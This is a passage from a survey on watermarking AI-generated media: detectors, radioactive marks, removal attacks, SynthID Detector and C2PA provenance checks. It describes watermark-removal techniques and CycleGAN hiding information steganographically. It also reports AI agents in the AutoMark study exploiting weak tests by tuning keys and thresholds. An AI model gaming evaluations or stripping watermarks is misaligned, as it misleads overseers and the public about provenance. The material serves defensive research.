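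Only some AI-generated pictures on the web have watermarks. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) found SynthID's watermark in 36 (18%) of 200 pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 that people had posted on Twitter, and in none of the pictures that were not AI-generated. OpenAI was still introducing the watermark at the time.

A network trained on that mixture could catch 18% of the fakes, with no false alarms, by learning to recognise SynthID. It would need other clues to catch the remaining 82%. If it behaved like the commercial speech detector, it would still catch unmarked fakes but would wrongly flag real photographs that carry the mark. As more generators mark their output by default, the mixture will become more like the one in the laboratory experiment, where unmarked fakes also went undetected.

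Adding the mark to real examples requires the encoder. Anyone can run PerTh's encoder, but Google keeps SynthID's private. A developer could instead discard marked fakes, but would then lose most examples from generators that mark everything. Stripping the marks would keep those examples, but removal tools leave traces of their own, and the network might learn those instead. Unmarked output supplied by the generator's owner would avoid both problems.

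A test set from the web can hide the shortcut, as the 0.7% error did. Testers can expose it by measuring errors separately on marked and unmarked media, both real and synthetic. Until they do, an investigator shouldn't treat the results of a watermark detector and an AI-media detector as independent evidence. If someone forges a company's watermark onto a photograph of a real flood, both detectors may classify the photograph as synthetic because of the same forged signal.

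## How models learn to reproduce or lose watermarks

An image generator trained on pictures from the web can learn a watermark from them, as an AI-media detector can, and may then add it to pictures that the watermark's owner never marked. Many other watermarks are lost in training and don't appear in the new model's pictures. Both can happen without anyone intending it, whereas in an attack people train a network to remove watermarks or tell an AI agent to do it. A network can also learn to hide information in pictures without any watermark to copy, if its training happens to reward hiding.

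### Hiding that nobody asked for

CycleGAN, a method from 2017, translates pictures from one kind to another, such as aerial photographs into street maps. It trains two networks together. Network F turns a photograph x into a map, and network G turns a map y into a photograph. Training reduces

‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

which is the difference between each picture and the version that comes back after a round trip. Two more networks try to tell generated maps and photographs from real ones, which pushes F and G towards realistic results.

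These goals conflict. A map does not show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree, so many photographs correspond to the same map, and G should be unable to restore the original one. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) found that F was storing the missing details invisibly in the map. They trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, then tested it on new photographs, including one of a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map looked plain grey at that spot, yet G restored the dots exactly.

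Several tests showed that most of the information was in faint, fine detail. When Chu and colleagues amplified the local contrast of a generated map, areas that had looked blank showed fine texture that a real map lacked. Random noise of about three grey levels, too faint to see, disrupted the reconstructed photograph almost as much as noise of any strength could. Saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which varies little between neighbouring pixels, did hardly any harm.

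The team also made two copies of a photograph, pasted a tree onto a grass field at a different place in each, and recorded how each tree changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G drew both trees. Adding the same change to an unrelated map did not reliably produce a tree, so the code depended partly on the picture.

CycleGAN learned this code without anyone designing it, through training with the same structure as HiDDeN's. F acts as the encoder and G as the decoder, the photograph is the message, and the requirement that the map look realistic limits the visible change. JPEG compression destroyed the code, probably because CycleGAN's training did not edit the images passed between the two networks. It also destroyed HiDDeN's marks when that system was trained without edits. Chu and colleagues compare the process to an adversarial attack in which the target is also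 trained to make the attack succeed. As training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map could make G produce a chosen photograph.

"CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography" suggests giving the map an extra channel where the first network, F, could store the details openly, but leaves that for future work. The paper's warning applies to systems that chain networks together and reward the second for recovering what the first received. Ordinary text-to-image generators have no such second network, so the CycleGAN findings give little reason to expect hidden messages in the images these generators produce.

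### From teacher to student

Researchers call a watermark radioactive if it persists in the outputs of a new model trained on watermarked data. To test this, they generate watermarked pictures with a teacher model, train a student model on them, and run the watermark detector on the student's new pictures. *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) tests five watermarks this way, including Recipe, which marks the training pictures before any model is trained on them, and WIAR, the team's own design. Student models also reproduce two later watermarks, BitMark (Kerner, Meintz and colleagues, *BitMark for Infinity*, 2025) and SERUM (Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues, *SERUM*, 2026).

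These tests used three types of student. Pixel diffusion models remove noise from the pixels, while latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion work on a compressed form of the picture. Autoregressive models predict each piece of a picture from the earlier pieces, as a language model does with words. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate, so a student that scores 1% has lost the mark.

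| Watermark | Teacher | Student | Teacher's pictures detected | Student's pictures detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Pixel diffusion | Pixel diffusion | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Tree-Ring | Latent diffusion | Pixel diffusion | 100% | 80.4% |
| Tree-Ring, Stable Signature or pseudorandom code | Latent diffusion | Latent diffusion | 100% | 1% |
| WIAR | Autoregressive | Same model | 90–97% | 29–38% |
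| BitMark | Infinity (autoregressive) | Infinity | 100% | 99.7% |
| BitMark | Infinity | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 100% | 98.9% |
| SERUM | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 1.4, light retraining | 100% | 52.3% |
| SERUM | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 1.4, full retraining | 100% | 77.1% |
| SERUM | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SANA, full retraining | 100% | 96.8% |

Most of the students were existing models that the researchers trained further, because training a large generator from scratch costs too much. The three papers share two senior authors, so nearly all of this evidence comes from one research group.

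Latent diffusion student models did not reproduce the older watermarks, even under extreme training conditions. Meintz and colleagues trained students for 800 passes over a single watermarked picture, and the detectors found no watermark in the students' output.

Recipe's mark never reaches the student. When the researchers ran marked pictures through Stable Diffusion's compression network and back, detection fell from 100% to 1%, much as it does for fragile marks in a regeneration attack. Tree-Ring, Stable Signature and the pseudorandom code survive compression, so they must be lost later in training. Meintz and colleagues attribute this loss to the way latent diffusion models are trained, by adding noise to compressed pictures and learning to remove it. As evidence, they point out that Tree-Ring did carry over to a pixel diffusion student. However, that student also worked with pictures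 of only 32 by 32 pixels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

Another reason may be that the detectors for Tree-Ring and the pseudorandom code look for a pattern in a picture's starting noise, but a student starts every picture from its own fresh noise. The student can reproduce the mark only if the teacher's patterned noise gave the training pictures a common feature it could learn. Pseudorandom codes are designed to prevent this.

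### What makes a mark learnable

A generator learns what its training pictures have in common, so a mark that shifts every picture in the same way has the best chance of carrying over. Li, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *HMARK*, built a watermark on this principle. Their encoder adds a shift Δ to the deepest layer of a diffusion model, where the numbers describe what a picture shows, and uses the same Δ for every picture with the same payload. Each picture x then changes by roughly B(x) × Δ, where B(x) describes how its pixels respond to the shift. The average picture moves by

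Δμ ≈ E[B(x)] × Δ

where E is the average over the collection. Because Δ is constant, the changes need not cancel out, and a model that learns the marked collection learns it in its shifted form. The mark may slightly alter a person's apparent age or make-up, which viewers are unlikely to notice without the original.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a pixel diffusion model on watermarked portraits. Their detector then distinguished the model's output from that of an untouched model with 98.6% accuracy (guessing gives 50%) and correctly read 95.1% of the bits in an 8-bit payload. As few as 1,000 watermarked portraits were enough for detection. Longer payloads carried over less well, with only 68.7% accuracy at 32 bits. The researchers did not test latent diffusion, which they say may require additional training.

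Recipe dropped to about 51% accuracy in this comparison, although it had passed almost intact between the pixel models in the table. The student here was an existing model given some further training, whereas the earlier students learned from marked pictures from the start. Recipe's decoder also read only 57% of the bits before any student was involved. The test is therefore weak evidence of how Recipe performs at its best.

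SERUM puts a constant pattern into the starting noise:

η′ = √(1 − α) × η + √α × A

Here η is fresh noise, A is a fixed noise pattern used as the watermark, and α is its share. At the usual setting of α = 0.5, half of the variation in the starting noise is the same in every picture. This shared noise slightly changes shapes and perspective in the generated pictures, and a student can evidently learn those regularities. A small network detects the mark in the compressed picture without recovering any starting noise, which probably helps when the picture comes from a student. Kociszewski and colleagues present this as the first demonstration that watermarked diffusion outputs can be radioactive, although the Tree-Ring result with a pixel diffusion student came earlier.

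BitMark adapts a method from text. The Infinity model generates a picture as a long string of bits, and Kerner and colleagues divide all short bit sequences into a green list and a red list. At each step, the program slightly raises the probability of the bit that would complete a green sequence. To test a picture, the detector turns it back into bits, counts the green sequences C among the total T, and computes

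z = (C − T/2) / √(T/4)

About 50% of the sequences in an unmarked picture are green. Marked pictures averaged 57.6%, with an average z-score of 87.8, which implies roughly 330,000 sequences per picture. With that many sequences, the detector can find a bias toward green that is far too weak to affect any one detail.

Working on single bits matters because turning a picture back into bits is inexact. Infinity groups its bits into tokens of 32. When the bits are converted to an image and back, about 77% of them are unchanged, but only 2.4% of whole tokens are. WIAR marks whole tokens in other models. In one of the two designs tested, about 65% of tokens are unchanged after the same process. The loss of tokens may be one reason why student models inherit WIAR's watermark less reliably.

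Kerner and colleagues attribute BitMark's success with Stable Diffusion to the tilt being present at every scale, from the coarse layout to the finest detail, so neither compression nor added noise removes all of it. A regeneration attack puts a mark through much the same process, and the results agree with those from tests of whether students inherit the mark. After versions of the CtrlRegen attack, BitMark was still detectable in 91.6% of pictures and SERUM in 99.6%. Stable Signature, which students do not inherit, was detectable in fewer than 1%.

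If a student model can learn a pattern shared across watermarked pictures, an attacker can find it too. The starting noise of two SERUM pictures has a correlation of about 0.5, whereas unrelated arrays of that size usually correlate by less than 0.02. Anyone who can estimate the starting noise of a few pictures could notice this and average the estimates to isolate the pattern. A designer who wants student models to inherit a watermark probably has to give up the undetectability that pseudorandom codes offer.

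### Why text marks carry over more easily

The green and red lists come from KGW, a watermark for language models. KGW uses a secret key and the preceding words to determine which next words are green, and makes those words slightly more likely. According to Meintz and colleagues, Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that a language model fine-tuned on watermarked text leaves traces of the watermark in its own writing.

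The main obstacle to inheriting a watermark from images does not arise with text. A language model's tokens can be converted to words and back without error, so the student trains on exactly the choices that the teacher's watermark influenced. The student learns which tokens tend to follow which, and the watermark slightly changes those frequencies. If the watermark's green list depends on only one or two preceding tokens, the same combinations recur often. Kerner and colleagues warn that an attacker could then work out the green list by counting token pairs, which is in effect what a student does as it trains.

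### Proof of copying and false attribution

Even weak inheritance can expose a model that trained on another company's output, because that company can request as many pictures from the model as it needs. Suppose the detector flags 36% of the pictures from a student model that has inherited WIAR. In a test of 20 pictures, it would flag at least four about 96% of the time. If the true false-positive rate is 1% and errors are independent, it would flag four or more pictures from a model that had not trained on watermarked output only about 4 times in 100,000.

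The suspect model's false-positive rate may be higher than usual, though. Li and colleagues also trained a student on the same portraits without the mark, and their detector flagged 6.07% of the student's pictures. At that rate, a model trained without the mark would have at least four of 20 pictures flagged about 3% of the time. An accuser therefore needs to compare the suspect model with similar models trained without the marked data.

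A positive result also does not show that anyone copied deliberately. *Evaluating Dataset Watermarking for Fine-tuning Traceability of Customized Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that some marks carry over even when only a small share of the training pictures is marked, and a developer who collects pictures from the web may include marked ones without knowing it. Someone who copies deliberately can clean the data first. The same paper reports that existing marks were fragile under realistic conditions and that degrading and then restoring the training pictures removed them.

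An inherited watermark can also mislead anyone tracing where a single picture came from. BitMark's detector flags 99.7% of an Infinity student's pictures, so it cannot tell them from the teacher's. Labeling the student's pictures "made by AI" would still be correct, but naming the teacher's company as their source would be wrong. If the payload identifies a customer and a student is trained mostly on that customer's pictures, the customer could in principle be blamed for the student's output. The evidence for this is thin. In the 32-bit HMARK test, about 22 bits came through correctly, and an unrelated payload would match at least that many about 2.5% of the time.

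Kerner and colleagues designed BitMark to help a company keep its own models' output out of its training data, because models that train repeatedly on generated pictures get worse, a process known as model collapse. Inheritance is helpful here because the company can also filter out pictures from other people's models that were trained on its output and inherited the mark.

When the mark does not carry over, retraining can be used to evade detection. Someone can collect pictures from a generator that uses Tree-Ring, train a latent diffusion model on them, and offer similar pictures that the detector does not recognise. The new pictures have different compositions, so this method can't remove the mark from a particular picture. It is more useful to someone who wants an unmarked imitation of a commercial generator than to someone who wants to pass off one fabricated photograph as real.

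### Training a mark out of open weights

Users can weaken a watermark built into a published model's weights just by adapting the model to their own needs. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) reports fine-tuning two generators, both trained to mark their output, on 50 unmarked pictures of a single kind of object. After 2,500 training steps, bit accuracy had fallen to 82% for the diffusion model and 76% for the autoregressive one, even though the steps were small. A mark in the latent decoder, such as Stable Signature's, is unaffected by changes to the rest of the model.

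Language models lose their watermarks in a similar way. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) presents a watermark for models that route each piece of text through a few of many specialised sub-networks, and compares it with two other watermarks stored in the weights. Each marked model was trained further on ordinary web text. The table shows how much marked text the detectors still recognised after 1,000 steps, at a 1% false-positive rate.

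| Watermark in the weights | OLMoE model | DeepSeek model |
|---|---|---|
| KGW-D | 17.2% | 18.6% |
| GaussMark, adapted version | 38.5% | 37.2% |
| WoE | 60.4% | 65.5% |

WoE declined mostly within the first 500 steps and then levelled off. A 60% detection rate may be enough to identify the model from a long text or a large sample, but two in five individual texts already go undetected.

Whether a model keeps its watermark after further training depends on the content of the new data as well as the amount. *OpenStamp* (2026) notes that after a model is trained on instructions and answers, its watermark can stay strong in general text but weaken in responses to instructions. Since most people use language models by giving them instructions, a test on general text can overstate how well the watermark has survived.

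An attacker can also train a model specifically to remove its watermark. *Cert-LAS* (2026) describes such an attack on SleeperMark, a watermark for image generators. The attack trains the model to leave the watermark's signal out of its images until the decoder reads only zeros instead of the owner's bits. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, the attack requires some knowledge of the watermark.

### Programs built to remove marks

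Other removers alter the generated images rather than the generator. The fast version of Cao and colleagues' MarkNull, for example, is a network trained to remove watermarks from images. Removal can also be benign. Kociszewski and colleagues mention that TrustMark's developers trained a companion network to remove their own watermark.

An attacker who has only one marked picture usually can't tell whether an edit has damaged the mark. *ProxyEraseAgent* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the decoders of publicly available watermarks as substitutes for the unknown decoder. It picks the three that respond most strongly to the picture, then searches for a sequence of edits that changes their outputs while keeping the visible difference small. "Agent" here means this search procedure, not a language model that decides to attack a watermark.

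In tests on 100 small pictures for each of 11 watermarks, the program succeeded 94.8% of the time without access to the target's decoder. The best single type of edit succeeded 79.5% of the time. With the three decoders chosen at random, the program still succeeded 89% of the time, so most of its advantage comes from having some feedback and combining edits.

Yao and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the decoder misread at least 10% of the bits. This threshold is lenient, because an owner who knows the payload could still recognise a mark with 90% of its bits right. On average, however, the decoder misread 37% of the bits.

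Researchers have also asked language models to remove watermarks. In *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), which concerns marks hidden in records of an AI agent's actions, they told a model that the records might contain a watermark and explicitly instructed it to rewrite them without the mark.

### AI agents that design watermarks

In the best-documented case of AI agents doing watermark research on their own, the agents worked on defense. *AUTOMARK* (Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev, 2026) asked them to invent better watermarks for text. The four runs used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at two levels of effort, Anthropic's Opus 5 and Google's Gemini-3.8 Flash. Each agent wrote a complete scheme in a sandbox and submitted it to a private test, and the next agent could study the results. The runs produced 52 schemes in total, and each run cost between $14 and $436.

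On new English prompts, the detector for one of these schemes, ConcordMark, recognised 82% of marked texts after another model had paraphrased them, compared with 71% for the best of three established watermarks. When the researchers replaced words with synonyms, ConcordMark's detector recognised 48% and the best older scheme's 12%. The agents also found a better way to keep a marked model's answers varied, by blending the keyed random numbers with fresh ones. Their formula has the same form as SERUM's mixture of a fixed pattern and fresh noise. Gemini-3.8 Flash, the cheapest of the agents, only adjusted the settings of an existing scheme.

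Gloaguen and colleagues put much of their effort into tests that the agents could not exploit. One condition is that for any text ω and any threshold α,

P(p-value of ω ≤ α) ≤ α

where the probability is over randomly chosen keys. This rules out a detector that flags some texts under every key, but it is not sufficient. Suppose that the key sorts all words and punctuation marks into 100 groups, and the detector flags any text whose last symbol is in the first group. Averaged over keys, it flags 1% of texts. But if a particular key puts the full stop in the first group, the detector will flag most human writing. A second condition therefore limits how many keys may produce too many false alarms. Two of the established watermarks, including Google's SynthID for text, failed this check in the versions tested.

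Earlier, weaker tests show why these conditions were necessary. One agent combined its watermark detector with a classifier that recognised AI-written text in general. The combined detector kept to a false-positive rate of 1% on human texts but flagged 31% of unmarked AI-written replies as watermarked. Another agent chose the key that scored best on the public test data. A third set its threshold so that the number of flagged human texts stayed just within the limit, and said so in its submission. The final test keeps its data private and tries several keys.

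The study covers only text and did not test whether the watermark is secure against forgers or whether student models inherit it. It shows that agents can improve a watermark on the qualities being measured, and that they may exploit gaps in the measurements.

None of these experiments shows a model removing or forging watermarks unprompted. CycleGAN hid information without being designed to, but it had no watermark to attack. A student model that inherits a watermark adds it to images the owner never marked, which meets the definition of forgery, but it does this by imitating its training data. The agents in the AutoMark study exploited their tests without being told to, but they were building watermarks. The systems that removed watermarks had all been trained or instructed to do so.

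None of these studies was set up to look for models removing watermarks without being told to, so the absence of such a case is weak evidence that they would not do it. A direct test could give an agent an ordinary task that a watermark obstructs, such as preparing pictures for a website that rejects marked files, and record whether it removes the marks when its instructions don't mention removal.

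## How marks and signed records are checked in practice

An editor who receives a picture of a flooded street can check its origin with a watermark detector, which examines the pixels, and a C2PA verifier, which reads the signed record attached to the file, if it is still there. Both tools return short results that are easy to misread.

### Google's SynthID Detector

On October 7, 2026, Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public after more than a year of tests with journalists and researchers. The free website looks for SynthID marks in images, video and audio. *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the detector recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean internet company, and that Apple is to follow. OpenAI adopted the watermark in May 2026.

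By its own count, Google had marked more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023, up from more than 100 billion in May. It had also marked 240,000 years of audio. If both image and video figures are close to the true totals, Google marked more than half a billion files a day between the two counts. People were making about a million checks a day through Google Search, Gemini and Chrome, or one for every several hundred newly marked files.

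To check the flood picture, the editor signs in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account and uploads the file. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that Google offers no other means of access. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the site limits daily checks and that its terms forbid bulk checking by software. Google deletes the file after returning a result but keeps a signature of it for 24 hours. An editor with a confidential picture has to decide whether that is acceptable, because the decoder runs only on Google's servers.

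Other public checkers cover fewer companies:

| Checker | Whose marks it reads | Media |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao | Images, video, audio |
| Gemini | Google | Images, video, audio |
| OpenAI's verification page | OpenAI | Images, audio |
| Meta's checker | Meta's Muse Image models | Images |

Both Gemini and OpenAI's page also look for C2PA records, according to the European Broadcasting Union. An editor who knows only about the Gemini check could get a negative result for a ChatGPT picture that carries an intact SynthID mark.

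### What the two answers mean

The portal returns either "Watermark detected" or "Watermark not detected". According to Rijo's summary of the portal's FAQ, "not detected" means the program found no confident signal, and AI may still have made or altered the file. The front page carries the warning "This is not a general AI detector."

Many synthetic pictures never had a SynthID mark. Their makers may use a different watermark or none, and a picture that ChatGPT generated in April 2026 predates OpenAI's adoption of SynthID. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He et al., 2026) cites a survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking. Other pictures lose their marks through editing or deliberate removal. According to Constantin, Reuters found in July 2026 that Meta's checker missed cropped versions of Meta's own fakes.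 Google asks users in its FAQ to upload the best copy they have, because heavy compression makes detection less accurate.

A detector can also find a mark in a picture of a real event. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a help page for Gemini, explains that a mark means Google's AI created or edited all or part of the picture. Suppose a photographer takes a real picture of the flood and asks an AI editing tool to remove a lamp post. The tool returns a marked file and the detector correctly finds the mark, but the street really was under water. Google's sample result reads "was made or edited with Google AI" and includes a warning that the file may have changed since.

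Knowing which part of a picture carries the mark would help an editor tell a repaired corner from an invented flood. *SynthID Detector*, Google's announcement of the 2025 test version, described a portal that would highlight the parts most likely to carry the mark. The current FAQ describes this only for video and audio, where the portal flags the marked segments. For a still image, the portal reports only whether a mark exists. An editor can ask the photographer for the original file and compare the two. This also helps when a forger may have copied the mark onto a photograph that no AI tool touched.

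### Why the share of marked images matters

When marked images are rare, most of a detector's positive results can be wrong even if its false-positive rate is low. Suppose a platform scans 1,000,000 unmarked images and 10,000 marked ones with a detector that has a 99% true-positive rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate. The detector finds 9,900 of the marked images and wrongly flags 1,000 of the unmarked ones. If there were only 100 marked images, it would find 99 of them and still produce 1,000 false alarms.

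| | 10,000 marked images | 100 marked images |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked images | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Marked images found | 9,900 | 99 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of flagged images that carry a mark | 90.8% | 9.0% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. The last row follows from

P(marked | flagged) = TPR × s / (TPR × s + FPR × (1 − s))

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates and s is the share of marked images. When s is small, the false-positive rate matters far more than the true-positive rate. Finding all 100 marked images instead of 99 would raise the result from 9.0% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to one in a million would leave about one false alarm and raise it to 99%.

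An editor usually checks a picture because something about it looks wrong, so marked files probably make up a much larger share of uploads to the portal than of files on a platform that scans everything. According to the portal's FAQ, the detector can, in very rare cases, report a mark in a file that never had one. Google has not published an error rate for the portal, so users can't calculate how much a positive result should change their minds. Uploading the same file again does not help much, because a detector that misreads a picture once will usually misread it again.

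The value of a negative result depends more on how many generators use the mark than on the detector's accuracy. In the example with 10,000 marked images, suppose that 50,000 of the million unmarked images are also synthetic, from generators that add no mark. Synthetic images then make up 5.9% of the total before the check and 5.0% of the images the detector doesn't flag. A detector that never missed a mark would still leave 5.0%, because those 50,000 images have no mark to find. The platform therefore learns very little about any one image from a negative result.

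### Who should be able to use a detector

Someone who edits a picture to destroy its watermark can't see whether the edit worked, but a public detector lets them check, just as it lets an honest reader check whether a picture is marked. Google's portal and its checks in Search, Gemini and Chrome all have this drawback. Without public detectors, readers would have to depend on what the company or a few chosen newsrooms tell them.

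#### Query limits

A daily limit on checks works best against attacks that need many answers, but Jiang and colleagues needed fewer than 100 for each watermark they attacked. If a site allowed 20 checks a day, an attacker could collect 100 answers in five days with one account, or in one day with five accounts. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the range in which the detector's threshold lies, so ten well-chosen queries can narrow that range to about a thousandth of its original size.

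A limit also doesn't stop somebody with one fabricated photograph and a removal tool that usually works, because that person needs only one answer from the portal to confirm that the mark is gone. Limits are more useful against an attacker who wants to remove marks from thousands of pictures or train a substitute detector on the portal's answers.

Requiring an account makes it easier to notice somebody who uploads many versions of one picture. The 24-hour signature might help if it also matches near-copies, but an attacker could wait a day between versions. The same limits inconvenience a fact-checking organisation with hundreds of pictures to check after a disaster.

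#### Abstention

A detector can make evasion harder by answering "inconclusive" when a score is close to the threshold. The toy watermark described earlier raises the score from about 0 to 10.2 standard deviations, and the detector reports a mark above 5.1. An attacker therefore has to remove half of the signal to get "not detected". If the detector answered "inconclusive" for scores between 3 and 5.1, the attacker would have to remove 71%, which normally damages the picture more. About 1.3 in 1,000 unmarked pictures would also get the inconclusive answer, so the change would have little effect on honest users.

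The extra answer gives the attacker more information, though. A change from "detected" to "inconclusive" shows that an edit is working, while a detector with two answers would show no change until the mark was gone. Google's portal puts uncertain cases under "not detected", which avoids that hint but makes the negative answer less conclusive. Quiring and colleagues instead made their detector answer at random when a picture did not resemble an ordinary edit. This makes the feedback unreliable for an attacker, but a public service that worked this way could give two readers different answers about the same picture, which would be a good reason to stop trusting it.

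#### Secret decoders

Google shows the public detection results but keeps its decoder private. Meta has released PixelSeal's decoder, so anyone can check a file for that watermark on their own computer, without an account or an upload, and researchers can measure the decoder's error rate. Attackers can also use the decoder to calculate which small changes lower the detection score, instead of finding them by trial and error, and nobody can limit or monitor their attempts.

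At the other extreme, a company can give even the answers only to people it trusts, as Google did with the portal until October. This removes the attacker's easiest way to test an edit, but it does not make a watermark safe. Yao and colleagues removed most of the marks they attacked by substituting the decoders of other, publicly available watermarks. Readers also lose all access and must trust the company's account of its own errors.

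If attackers can already remove a watermark without the detector, keeping the decoder private but giving the public limited answers from it seems the better compromise. The answers are useful to ordinary readers and give a capable attacker only a modest advantage. The case for restricting answers is stronger when the attacker wants to forge the mark, since forgery takes more knowledge of the signal than removal does.

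### How a watermark leads back to a lost record

Suppose the flood picture reached the editor as a screenshot. The screenshot has no C2PA record, but the picture's publisher may have kept a copy of the record on a server and put the record's identifier into a watermark in the picture. The C2PA specification calls this link a soft binding, as opposed to the hard binding between a record and the exact bytes of its file.

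To recover the signed record, the editor's software decodes the watermark to read the identifier, then sends the identifier to a repository through an interface that the C2PA standard defines. The repository returns the record, and the editor can compare the picture with the history in it. Google's portal can't start this process because it reports whether a mark is present but doesn't return an identifier.

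The recovered record describes the file that the publisher signed, not the screenshot. Someone may have changed a face or a shop sign after the file was signed without destroying the watermark. The specification therefore forbids software from treating a soft binding as a hard one. If the repository also keeps the original picture, the editor can compare it with the screenshot, which would also expose a watermark that a forger had copied from another picture.

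Kazempourradi and colleagues tested these links in a benchmark published in October 2026. On September 16, the official C2PA list contained 53 methods for making them, of which 44 were watermarks and nine were fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from the picture and compares with a registry. Fingerprints add nothing to the picture, so publishers can use them for old archives, but each search may return the wrong entry.

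#### Reading an unknown identifier

One variant of Adobe's TrustMark carries 100 bits, of which 61 hold the identifier and 35 allow error correction. Kazempourradi and colleagues recovered the exact identifier from every picture after ordinary JPEG compression, and about 85% of the time across all 14 edits they tested. When they cropped pictures to the middle half of their width and height, TrustMark's bit accuracy fell to about chance, while Meta's WAM, which carries 32 bits, still had a bit accuracy of 96.4%.

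TrustMark sometimes finds valid payloads in unmarked pictures, but this is less serious when the payload has to match a stored record. There are 2⁶¹ possible identifiers. If a registry holds a million records and false readings are spread evenly, about 4 in 10 trillion false readings would match a real record. Software should therefore wait for the registry to return a record before reporting a recovered origin.

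PixelSeal has no error correction, so a service has to compare the 256 bits it reads with every registered identifier and accept one that is close enough. Kazempourradi and colleagues required 167 matching bits, which random bits reach less than once in a million comparisons. With a million identifiers in the registry, this threshold no longer gives useful protection against false matches. Requiring 192 matches lowers the chance to about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ per comparison. With a billion identifiers, the total chance of a false match would be about one in four million. PixelSeal at its default strength misreads so few bits after JPEG compression that most compressed copies would still reach 192 matches easily.

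Short payloads can't reliably give each recording a unique identifier. AudioSeal carries 16 bits, enough for 65,536 identifiers. When Kazempourradi and colleagues gave 200 recordings random identifiers, two recordings received the same one. The chance of at least one such collision among 200 recordings is about one in four, and a registry with more than 65,536 recordings could not avoid them.

#### Fingerprints and false matches

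To test fingerprints, Kazempourradi and colleagues built a registry of about 99,000 product photographs and altered some of them in 35 ways, including heavy crops, rotation, meme captions and simulated re-photography. They set the false-match rate at one in 10 million per comparison. The best copy detectors, which were trained on data licensed only for non-commercial use, found up to 75.5% of the altered pictures. DINOv2, the best method that a company could freely use, found 65.0%.

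The number of false matches grows with the registry. If p is the false-match rate per comparison and N the number of registered pictures, a picture that is not in the registry produces on average

expected false matches = N × p

With 99,000 pictures this is about 0.01, or one false match per hundred searches. With 10 million it would be one per search. Most of the false matches in the test came from near-copies in the catalogue, so a news archive with many photographs of the same event might also produce false matches. A false match attaches someone else's history to the picture, which can mislead an editor more than finding no record.

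Watermarks and fingerprints failed on different copies. When the two were tested together, at least one succeeded on 69% of the altered images. The best copy detectors did better alone, presumably because the combined test used a freely available fingerprint. In either case, a substantial share of altered copies could not be traced to a record, though several of the edits were much harsher than a screenshot.

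Watermarks and fingerprints can also interfere with each other. Adding a watermark changed the ISCC code, an open standard fingerprint, so much that 62.0% of images no longer matched their originals. A publisher should be able to avoid this by computing the fingerprint after adding the mark. Kazempourradi and colleagues also found that computers with different processors could read different bits from the same file, because they converted its colours differently. A link that works on the publisher's server may therefore fail on a reader's laptop when the mark is already weak.

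### When the record and the watermark disagree

A valid C2PA signature shows who signed a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is true or complete. Nemecek and colleagues point out that the specification does not require a signer to disclose that AI made the picture. A synthetic picture can therefore have a valid record that lists only a human edit, while its pixels contain a watermark from the generator. They call this contradiction an "Integrity Clash".

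The possible combinations are:

| Signed record | Watermark detected | Watermark not detected |
|---|---|---|
| None, or invalid | AI probably made or edited the file | No evidence of origin |
| Valid, lists an AI origin | Both signals agree | AI origin rests on the record alone |
| Valid, lists no AI origin | Contradiction | History rests on the record alone |

Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL and watermarked them with PixelSeal. They then made two sets of copies and attached signed records to both. The records in one set disclosed the AI origin, while those in the other described an edit in a photo program and omitted the origin. They used the same certificate to sign both sets, and the signatures in both were valid. Signing did not alter the pixels, so the watermark was equally readable in both sets.

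The researchers submitted three versions of one picture to Content Credentials Verify, a public website that displays C2PA records. One version had no record, one had an honest record, and one had a misleading record. The site reported that it found no record for the first, identified the second as AI-generated, and displayed the third as a human edit. It did not check for a watermark. Its only warning was that it did not recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had issued the certificate themselves. They argue that a certificate from an ordinary editing program would remove that warning. This is plausible, but they did not test it with a commercial program or on a social media platform.

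#### The joint check

They propose running both checks and comparing the results. Their program reports a contradiction if the record is valid but lists no AI origin, and at least 75% of the watermark's bits match. They tested it on 3,500 images: 500 each with no signals, with only a watermark, with an honest record and with a misleading record, and another 1,500 that they had compressed, cropped or passed through a simulated screenshot before adding the misleading record. The program classified every image correctly.

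The perfect score reflects the robustness of PixelSeal's watermark more than the quality of the comparison, since fixed rules determine the classification once the program has read the record and checked for the watermark. Even in the worst edited picture, the program read 90.2% of the watermark's bits correctly, far above the threshold, and it knew which payload to expect. If edits destroyed a weaker watermark or an attacker removed it, the misleading record would be the only evidence. Nemecek and colleagues acknowledge that this case may be more dangerous than a contradiction, since their check cannot detect it.

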